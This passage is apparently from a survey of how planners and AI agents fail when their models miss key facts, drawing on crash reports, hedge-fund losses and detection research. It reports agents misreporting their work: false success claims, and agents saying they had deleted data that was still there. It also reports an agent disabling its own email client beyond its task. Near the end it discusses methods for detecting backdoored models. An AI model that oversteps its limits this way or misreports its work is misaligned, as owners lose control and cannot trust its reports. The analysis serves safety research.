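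Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, applied the same kind of renaming to 360 new problems from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld:

| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

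Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the domains despite the new names, which may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names. Unfamiliar names are therefore no longer a serious obstacle for a strong model, at least when the problem description is complete and correct, whereas the descriptions in the robot tasks leave out the key fact.

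### From simulated traps to real breakdowns

Every task in the robot benchmark contains a trap, but such traps may be rare in ordinary use. If one box in a thousand had an invisible lid, an agent that assumed there was none would be right 999 times, and testing every box would waste a lot of time. This doesn't justify continuing to assume there is no lid after the agent's arm has stopped short several times.

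The simulated tasks are harder than real ones in some ways. In one task, a transparent panel doesn't appear in either camera image, whereas real glass might show a reflection. Other features make the tasks easier. Each has a solution that the robot can carry out, most restart undamaged after a failure, and the agent always eventually learns that it has failed. In a silent breakdown the agent may never learn this, so first-attempt success is a better guide to how it would handle one than success within three attempts.

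The games in ARC-AGI-3 are further from ordinary work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argued that the games make the same demands on agents as real tasks do. After GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score, ARC Prize stressed that the games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

Silent changes to software more closely resemble problems that occur outside the laboratory. Xu, Yin and colleagues found that priority 1 means the highest priority in some interfaces to the task manager Todoist and the lowest in others. They also cite a test in which four of five commercial services ignored an unknown field without reporting an error. Their experiment changes one detail at a time, but real changes often come in groups. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), tools are removed or replaced, and the documentation is unreliable. The best system tested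 completed 42.3 percent of the tasks.

False reports of success also occur in ordinary use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collected users' accounts of problems with AI agents, counted 679 cases in which an agent misreported what it had done, about 10 percent of the total. In one, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one had never changed. People seldom write about tasks that went well, so these accounts don't show how often agents misreport their work.

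## Case reports from vehicles, aircraft, finance and AI agents

Accident investigators have to work back from the damage to the detail the planner was missing, which researchers running an experiment know in advance. Accident reports show how a breakdown unfolds in real conditions, sometimes to a fraction of a second, and what the operators, managers and regulators did meanwhile. But nobody investigates the trips on which the same gap in the model did no harm, so a collection of cases can't show how often such breakdowns happen. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make the missing detail look more obvious than it was at the time.

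### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked an object in her position until the impact and reported no fault in any sensor or system.

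The software classified nearby objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that a pedestrian would cross, but only from her measured movement and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

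| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
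| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The sensors had recorded her successive positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road, but each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second, because false alarms would otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to take over in that second, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely, which was no longer possible. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

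Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered it, so the company knew about a kind of behaviour that its software had no goal for. The frequency of such deaths is hard to estimate from one case. One death in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million, and even that range ignores the fact that we have the figure for this route only because someone died on it.

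After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and put a second operator back in each vehicle. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. But the engineers already knew which case the software had to pass, so the simulation is little evidence of how it would handle behaviour they hadn't anticipated.

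The NTSB's comparison with an attentive driver depends less on hindsight. Investigators measured what a driver could have seen and how quickly the vehicle could brake. They concluded that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section of road would have stopped in time.

### A pull-over with a person under the car

A manoeuvre meant to improve safety can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

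Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi's software classified the impact as a side collision. After a minor side collision, it makes sense to move out of traffic and come to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. But the software's description of the scene left out the pedestrian. Just before the impact, she was so close that the taxi's body hid much of her from its laser sensors, and the software had lost track of her.

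One of the taxi's front wheels spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software registered that the taxi wasn't moving as it should and gradually stopped it, without identifying the cause. If it hadn't stopped, the taxi might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

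Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that a vehicle that has just hit something should wait for a person to assess the scene. He suspects the designers were reluctant to have the taxis wait because the public had criticised Cruise for taxis that stopped and blocked traffic.

Cruise was slow to correct its own understanding of the crash. It first recorded a minor collision, although its remote staff had seen and heard what happened. Its crisis team didn't have clear evidence of the dragging until about six hours later. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise discussed the crash with regulators and the press, but the company didn't volunteer this. California suspended its permits on 24 October, the chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce. It also recalled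 950 vehicles to change the software. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise stated that a taxi with the update would have stayed where it was on 2 October.

Accounts of this crash differ over what the designers could have foreseen. The law firm that Cruise hired stressed that nothing would have happened if the human driver hadn't hit the pedestrian first. Koopman replies that designers have to expect other people's collisions. He notes that 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software didn't account for the possibility that the two might collide. Predicted paths in city traffic often come close without anyone being hurt, so this warning stands out more in hindsight, and one crash isn't enough to determine how many false alarms a more sensitive rule would have caused. Koopman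 also advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

### Hundreds of taxis asking for help

Stopping to ask a person can cause problems too, as Waymo found two years later in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software asks a remote assistant to confirm that the taxi can go, and the taxi waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

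The checks depend on only a few taxis needing help at once. That is the case when the lights fail at one junction, but in a citywide power cut hundreds of taxis face the same uncertainty at the same time. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, though it hasn't disclosed how many taxis each one supports. If each assistant took one minute per request, 70 assistants could handle 70 requests a minute. If 80 arrived each minute, the backlog would grow by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request would wait more than four minutes.

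Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that the taxis had few problems at dark signals during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its taxis drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The taxi drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest.

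Waymo's taxis also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the stops by this figure wouldn't give a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and one taxi could stop several times.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stationary taxi was in the way, and two fires where Waymo taxis obstructed firefighters. A member of the city's emergency staff spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency warns that the true number was probably higher, because its staff had more urgent work than recording incidents. It also warns that the effects of the taxis are hard to separate from those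 of the power cut.

This could happen without any taxi malfunctioning. A taxi waiting for confirmation was doing what its designers intended, and the problem appeared only across the fleet. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the vehicles' software. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, some taxis were blocking others, and such gridlock may be hard to clear if remote assistants treat each vehicle as independent.

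Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as without power. A Waymo director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that taxis there no longer need to ask for help at a dark signal. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and the four-way-stop rule is wrong when an officer is telling drivers to wait.

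In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they didn't stay stopped in response to police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall shows that a taxi can handle traffic lights correctly and still fail when a person directs traffic instead, but it doesn't show that the change for power cuts caused the problem.

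### Floods and roadworks

Several of Waymo's other recalls involve a hazard that the software had at least partly recognised. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio slowed at a flooded road but drove into the water, which swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after detecting a lane that might be impassable. Unlike a street map that omits bridge heights, the software's ontology therefore included the relevant hazard, flooding, but the software chose the wrong response to it.

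While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it updated its maps and restricted where or when the taxis could drive in bad weather, according to NHTSA. The weather restriction keeps the taxis away from conditions in which their response to water is unreliable, but doesn't improve that response.

The same visible failure can have different causes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo vehicles could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone, or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better recognition would fix the first problem but wouldn't help a vehicle that recognised the zone and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall in which vehicles correctly stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or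 its stop arm was still out.

In November 2026, California banned Waymo's taxis from its freeways after several incidents. In one, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a taxi tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. Waymo's recalls don't show that its taxis are more dangerous than human drivers. A Waymo representative told San Francisco's supervisors that the taxis have 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury there than human drivers do. But crash statistics don't count an ambulance delayed by a taxi blocking the road. Shared software also makes errors harder to contain, because every taxi in a fleet may have the same defect, whereas one human driver misjudging a flood doesn't make other drivers more likely to misjudge it.

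### A detected fault on Air France 447

On Air France Flight 447, the crew misread the situation, rather than the software as in the Tempe and Cruise crashes. The automation correctly detected that its measurements were unreliable and handed control to the crew. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

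On one airliner at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected because it needs reliable speeds. The flight controls also switched to a mode that doesn't prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

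The aircraft was still flying normally, and keeping its attitude and engine power steady would have been enough to keep it that way. But the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Valid speed readings returned after about a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. The pilot mostly kept pulling the nose up, although recovery required lowering it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

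A stall warning sounded continuously on Flight 447 for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then became misleading because of an assumption in its design. It depends on small vanes that measure the angle of the oncoming air. When the measured speed is below 60 knots, the system treats the vanes' readings as invalid because there may be too little airflow to position them properly. That is sensible on the runway, but Flight 447 was falling so steeply, with its nose up, that its measured speed dropped below 60 knots in the air. The warning stopped although the stall had become worse. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

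The BEA found that the two co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. It recommended such training and asked regulators to consider requiring an instrument that shows pilots the angle at which air meets the wings. European regulators ordered airlines to replace most airspeed probes of the type used on Flight 447.

The recordings are easier to interpret for someone who already knows that the aircraft stalled. The pilots had just lost their speed readings, so they had reason to distrust their instruments, and one of them seemed to think they were flying too fast. The investigators also examined earlier flights that had lost their speed readings and continued safely. Handing control to the crew therefore didn't always end in disaster, but we can't estimate from these flights how likely it was to fail, because pilots don't report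 every brief loss of speed data.

### Funds that owned the same shares

In August 2007, quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares with statistical models, suffered losses that involved a detail no single fund could easily observe. Many of these funds bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short an equal amount of others, which means they borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market should then hardly affect the fund.

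For three days, many of these funds lost far more than their models had predicted. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tried to explain why in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They couldn't see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and shorts the best-performing ones. The last column of the table assumes a fund held $4 of shares and $4 of short positions for each $1 of its own money.

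| Day | Return without borrowing | Return with borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.9% | +23.7% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to close positions quickly, perhaps because lenders demanded more cash. This pushed down the prices of the shares those funds owned and pushed up the prices of the ones they had shorted. Other funds with similar positions lost money too. Many had rules that required them to reduce their positions after a loss, and their trades moved prices further in the same direction, causing more losses.

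The funds' models estimated risk mainly from past prices. They left out how many other funds owned the same shares, how much those funds had borrowed and what would make them sell. A rule to sell after a loss can protect one fund whose trades hardly affect prices, but it can make losses worse when many similar funds follow it together. Waymo's confirmation checks similarly caused delays when many taxis needed them at once.

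The managers could see their losses immediately, but not the cause. They should sell if the model had stopped working, but wait if other funds' sales had temporarily distorted prices. In the simulation, a fund with borrowed money lost about a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening and recovered most of the loss on Friday, but a fund that sold everything on Thursday would have missed the recovery.

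On Thursday, nobody knew that Friday's prices would make waiting look like the right decision, and lenders may have forced some funds to sell. The quick recovery supports Khandani and Lo's explanation, because bad news about the companies would probably have affected prices for longer. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, since they inferred the sales from simulated returns. The funds published nothing like a recall notice, so outsiders can't check what each of them changed.

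### Model-land

The risk calculated by a fund's model may differ greatly from the risk the fund faces. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) warn against confusing a real quantity with the quantity of the same name in a model. Model-land is their name for a hypothetical world in which simulations are perfect, so the best plan in the simulation is always the best plan in reality. In August 2007, the risk in a fund's model described how its shares might move if the future resembled the past, but left out the risk of forced sales by other funds.

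Thompson and Smith use the term Big Surprise for an important event that the model can't produce, like the low bridge for the navigation program. A Big Surprise shows that the model's probabilities depended on a false assumption, rather than just making one of the model's outcomes more or less likely.

Thompson and Smith also explain why a more detailed model may not help. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow until the forecast is useless. Forecasters can allow for this by running the same model from many slightly different starting points. A small error in the model's equations can grow in the same way, which Thompson and Smith call the Hawkmoth Effect. Running several different models is a weaker remedy for this kind of error, because there are infinitely many possible models and no clear reason to treat the chosen few as a fair sample.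 Adding detail can even make forecasts worse.

Thompson and Smith propose two ways out of model-land. When outcomes arrive quickly, as in weather forecasting, people can repeatedly test the model's predictions on new data and learn how far to trust them. When people can't wait for the outcome, they should ask experts to estimate how wrong the model might be. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change provides an example of the second approach. Climate models gave a range that, if taken at face value, had a 90 percent chance of containing the global temperature in 2100. The experts judged that the chance was only about two-thirds, which raised the probability of a temperature outside the range from 10 percent to about 33 percent.

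Neither method would necessarily have protected the funds. A trading model can be tested against new results every day, but if no large group of similar funds has to sell during the test, the results provide little evidence about what happens when one does. Uber had the same problem with its 50,000 trips. Experts can consider events that are missing from the data, but only if they think of them or leave some probability for events they haven't thought of. Thompson and Smith's advice is still useful because following it means stating that probability openly, whereas taking a forecast at face value implicitly sets it to zero.

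### An agent that disabled its email

AI agents can cause damage by treating a change in what they can access as a change in the world. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, file storage, access to a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

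One agent was trying to protect a secret in its email but had no tool for deleting messages. It disabled its email client, the program that reads and sends messages, and didn't properly check whether the sensitive information was gone. The agents' accounts were with ProtonMail, which stores messages on its own servers, so disabling the client wouldn't delete a message there.

The agent's plan did not distinguish a message it could no longer open from one that no longer existed, or account for what its owner would lose if the agent stopped handling email. The plan could run without an error, because a command to disable a program can succeed without achieving the purpose behind it. Shapira and colleagues also found the reverse problem, in which agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

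They judge that their agents could carry out tasks such as sending email and managing files, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and they should ask their owner. A deletion tool would have given this agent a better option, but wouldn't have made it stop and ask when some other tool was missing.

The researchers could study this failure in detail because they kept the agents' messages and files. But they also chose the setting and often tried to provoke mistakes, so their eleven main case studies don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The agents resisted some of these attempts, including a request to help send emails under a false identity. A single case proves that an agent can disable a useful tool without solving the problem. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would also have to count the times an agent lacked a tool and asked for help.

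## Detecting a breakdown

In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay still. She kept moving, but the software reported no fault. Comparing each prediction with her next position would have provided evidence of a problem. Other detectors check whether an input resembles the training data, whether small oddities are adding up over time, or whether a model reached its answer in its usual way.

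### Comparing predictions with outcomes

STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, produced plans for a robot called Shakey. The program that carried out these plans kept a table of the facts that each remaining step relied on. After every action, it looked for the latest step whose facts still held, so it could repeat a failed push or skip a step that had become unnecessary by chance. Checking a plan this way as it runs is called execution monitoring. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) describes monitors that also halt an action when it is stuck or taking too long.

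In *EMPIRIC* (2026), the agent controlling a robot lists the outcomes it expects from each step. It represents its uncertainty as a set of possible states, and an expected outcome fails if it holds in fewer than half of them. If the agent expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, it stops the plan and can gather more information or rewrite its simulator. *OPINE-World* (2026), a system for the ARC-AGI-3 games, also stops its plan when a prediction fails, then uses a few moves to collect related counterexamples.

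This kind of monitor can check an outcome only when it is due. *ConditionNET* (2025) learns what a scene should look like before and after each action. In one test, something went wrong in the middle of a movement. The network's output changed immediately, but the monitor had no expected state for that phase to compare it with, so it raised the alarm only when the action should have been complete.

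A mismatch also doesn't show whether the world has changed or the sensor is faulty. If a van's fuel gauge suddenly drops, either the gauge is faulty or the tank is leaking. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates the two by their effects, since a leak also reduces how far the van can go, while a faulty reading affects nothing else.

Statisticians make the same comparison for a whole data set with a posterior predictive check. They simulate many data sets from the fitted model and see whether a chosen quantity looks similar in the real data. The agent that had settled on a 0.6 chance of heads would almost never simulate a run with only 500 heads in 1,000 flips.

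Whether a check detects a breakdown depends on which quantity it measures. Suppose the delivery firm makes 500 trips a day, and trip times follow a bell curve with an average of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. One day, a low bridge delays one truck by 90 minutes. The day's average rises by only 0.18 minutes, well within its normal variation of about 0.45 minutes. But the day's longest trip takes two hours, about twice as long as the model predicts.

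### What SAIL-ON measured

From 2019 to 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called SAIL-ON to test whether AI systems could detect and handle changes their designers hadn't anticipated. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. Novelty in this sense depends on the agent, as a breakdown does, but it is a broader category because a false assumption may do no harm.

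*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams built agents while six others built the tests and kept them secret from the agents' designers. The tests covered eight types of novelty. In chess, for example, the board might gain columns, rooks and bishops might swap places, or captured pieces might return after a delay.

A trial starts under normal conditions, and the testers introduce a change at a point the agent doesn't know. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* scores detection in three ways:

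- the share of trials in which the agent announces a change after it has happened and not before
- the share in which it announces one too early
- the average delay, counting only the correctly detected trials

These scores have to be read together. An agent that announced a change at the end of every trial would detect nearly every change and never be early, but its delay would be very long. An agent that noticed only obvious changes would have a short delay, because missed changes don't count toward the delay.

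*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports how well an agent played Monopoly when the game changed. Each trial was 100 games against three standard opponents, and the change persisted once it appeared. The agent won 76 percent of games before any change. The table gives results for changes that the testers rated easy, medium and hard.

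| What changed | Correctly detected | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Values, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| New kinds of object or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Positions and colour groups of properties | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The agent kept expected values for quantities such as rents and dice probabilities, and compared them with what happened in the game. This may explain why it was best at detecting changes in quantities its model already represented. It was worse at detecting new kinds of object, which can require changing its ontology.

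Detection and performance were only loosely connected. The agent detected just 32 percent of the hard changes to the layout, yet won more games after them than before. It detected more of the hard new kinds of object, but won only 29 percent of games. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) describes another Monopoly agent that detected 73.8 percent of the hidden changes with no false alarms. Its win rate didn't always fall when it missed a change. Holder, Langley and colleagues conclude the same about the whole programme, in which some agents coped well without detecting anything because their approach didn't depend on the details that changed.

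A later experiment used sensor data from four real homes. Holder, Eaves and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, tested a system called OTACON, which calculates how surprising each reading x is under a model of normal life in the home:

surprisal = −ln P(x)

A reading with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. OTACON looks for a lasting shift in surprisal, then estimates when the shift began. The researchers gave it 200 days of data and introduced a change between days 30 and 50, such as visitors or a room whose sensors had stopped working. OTACON then recognised the residents' activities better than an existing method did for all eight types of change.

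Holder, Eaves and colleagues note that changes that are harder to adapt to tend to be easier to detect, because they reduce performance more. The Monopoly results fit this only partly, since the agent detected hard changes to values less often than easy ones.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A planner that waits for a prediction to fail may detect a breakdown too late, so another kind of detector examines the input before the agent acts on it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses a method called random network distillation, which starts with a neural network that has random weights and is never trained. A second network is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The networks' outputs match on familiar observations and diverge on unfamiliar ones, so the size of the difference measures how unusual an observation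 is.

This method needs no examples of failure, which can take a lot of work to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) mentions an earlier detector that needed about 2,000 extra robot runs to gather them. The method also lets the alarm threshold vary over the course of a task, since a score that is normal while a robot reaches for an object may be abnormal once the robot has gripped it.

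A planner can use the same kind of score when choosing a plan. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) penalises plans that pass through states unlike the training data. This improved planning in simulated robot tasks, and should weaken the optimiser's curse when the model's overestimates lie mostly in unfamiliar states.

Unfamiliar data is an unreliable sign that an abstraction has broken down. In one of the smart-home tests, the researchers switched on up to 30 extra sensors. This changed the data, but a program that kept using only the old sensors would have worked as well as before. An abstraction can also fail when the data looks familiar, because a photograph of Mill Street looks the same from a van as from a truck that is too tall to pass under the bridge.

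### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if breakdowns are rare. Suppose one step in 10,000 involves a breakdown, and a detector raises an alarm at 99 percent of breakdowns and 1 percent of normal steps. In 10,000 steps, it will on average raise 0.99 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098

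or about 1 percent. Someone who investigates every alarm makes about 102 checks for each breakdown found. That may be acceptable if a check means looking at a camera image again, but not if it means calling out an engineer.

If a breakdown lasts for several steps, the detector can wait for several alarms in a row. Suppose its mistakes at different steps are independent:

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per 10,000 steps | Chance of detecting a breakdown at the first opportunity | Share of alarms that are real | Extra steps before an alarm |
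|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 97% | 99% | 2 |

Two extra steps raise the share of real alarms from 1 to 99 percent, but a planner has time for them only if the harm happens slowly enough. At 50 km/h, a truck whose detector runs once a second travels 28 metres during those two steps. Harm can also start much sooner, as when the Cruise taxi started to drag the pedestrian about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.

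The improvement also depends on the mistakes being independent. Low sun might cause a camera to make errors for many seconds at a time. If each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of leading to another at the next step, three false alarms in a row will occur about 25 times in 10,000 steps. Only about 4 percent of the triple alarms will then be real.

### Accumulating evidence of a change

Waiting for three alarms in a row throws away information, because a very strange input counts the same as a slightly strange one. Sequential tests use the strength of the evidence at each step. *WATCH* (2025), which applies them to deployed AI systems, traces the idea at least to Abraham Wald's work in 1945. A recent version, the conformal test martingale, treats the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets that something has changed.

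The test starts with reference scores from normal operation, such as how uncertain an image classifier was about each of 1,000 ordinary images. For each new image, p is the share of reference scores that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, p is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with £1 and chooses a bet η between −2 and 2 before seeing each image. The gambler's wealth M then changes to

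M_new = M_old × (1 + η(p − 1/2))

Suppose η is 1 and the classifier is more uncertain about the new image than about 90 percent of the reference images. Then p is 0.9, and the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4, from £1 to £1.40. If the next image has p = 0.3, the factor is 0.8 and the wealth falls to £1.12.

When nothing has changed, p averages one half, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that a gambler who starts with £1 ever reaches 1/α pounds is therefore at most α. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, the monitor sounds the alarm at £20. If a change pushes every p to 0.9, the gambler reaches £20 in nine images. The 5 percent limit covers the monitor's whole run, whereas a detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate at every step has a 99 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 500 steps.

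1,000 reference scores only approximate normal operation, so recent versions charge a small penalty on every bet to keep the guarantee valid. But the penalty makes the gambler slowly lose money during a long quiet period and have to win it back after the change.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the initial £1 among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each step. The gambler who starts just after the change has no earlier losses. But each gambler has only a small share, and later starters have less, so the test still takes longer to detect later changes.

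One experiment tested the new method on a classifier that received up to 8,000 clean images and then corrupted ones, covering 15 kinds of corruption. With 1,000 reference images and the longest run of clean images, the new method took a median of 51 images to detect the change, compared with 245 for the earlier method. It detected 82 percent of the changes within 100 images, while the earlier method detected none that quickly. The new method kept its false alarm rate below 5 percent. All the methods had the most trouble with digital corruptions, such as heavy compression.

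Liu, Prinster and Orabona also prove that if a test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its worst-case delay in detecting a change must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change. The delay of an older test, CUSUM, doesn't grow this way, but CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Kummerfeld and Danks found a similar trade-off for methods that estimate the truth.

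An alarm from such a test means that the data stream as a whole has changed, even if no single input looks strange. The alarm doesn't determine what to do next, and the software package in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) deliberately leaves that decision to the user, who might retrain the model or only recalibrate it.

### The usual answer for an unusual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation unrelated to ARC Prize, describes a thief who replaces a diamond in a vault with a perfect fake between two frames of the security video. The picture stays the same, so a detector that examines only the picture can't detect the theft. The post considers a program that can predict what the cameras will show, including after a theft. Normally, the program produces a picture of a diamond because it predicts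 that the diamond will stay where it is. When it predicts the theft, it produces the same picture because it also predicts that the thief will leave a good copy.

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to identify the normal reason for a model's predictions on trusted examples, then test whether the same reason explains each new prediction. This differs from testing for unusual inputs, because a model can process an unusual input in its normal way or a normal input in an unusual way. ARC had no adequate definition of a "reason" when it published the proposal, so experimenters have used statistical substitutes.

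Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when a question mentioned one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned another. They trained detectors on the models' internal activity during easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

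The standard measure of a detector, AUROC, is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. In arithmetic, the best detectors scored at least 0.97, but in judging the sentiment of a text, the average scores were 0.49 for one model and 0.53 for the other. No detector worked well for every task and model. Detectors had mostly done better in an earlier version with only one name in each group, probably because they were detecting the name itself.

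EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods that estimate how a network's internal parts affect its answer didn't consistently beat simpler methods that only read the network's activity. Judging a batch of inputs together worked better than judging them one at a time.

The newest method gets much better results on a narrower problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a way to detect backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker has trained into a network and can set off with a trigger. The method makes many small random changes to the network's weights. After each change, it records the network's error on a set of trusted examples and how far its answer to the input being tested has moved from the original answer. If the network handles that input with the same internal mechanisms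 as the trusted examples, the two measurements rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that it uses different mechanisms.

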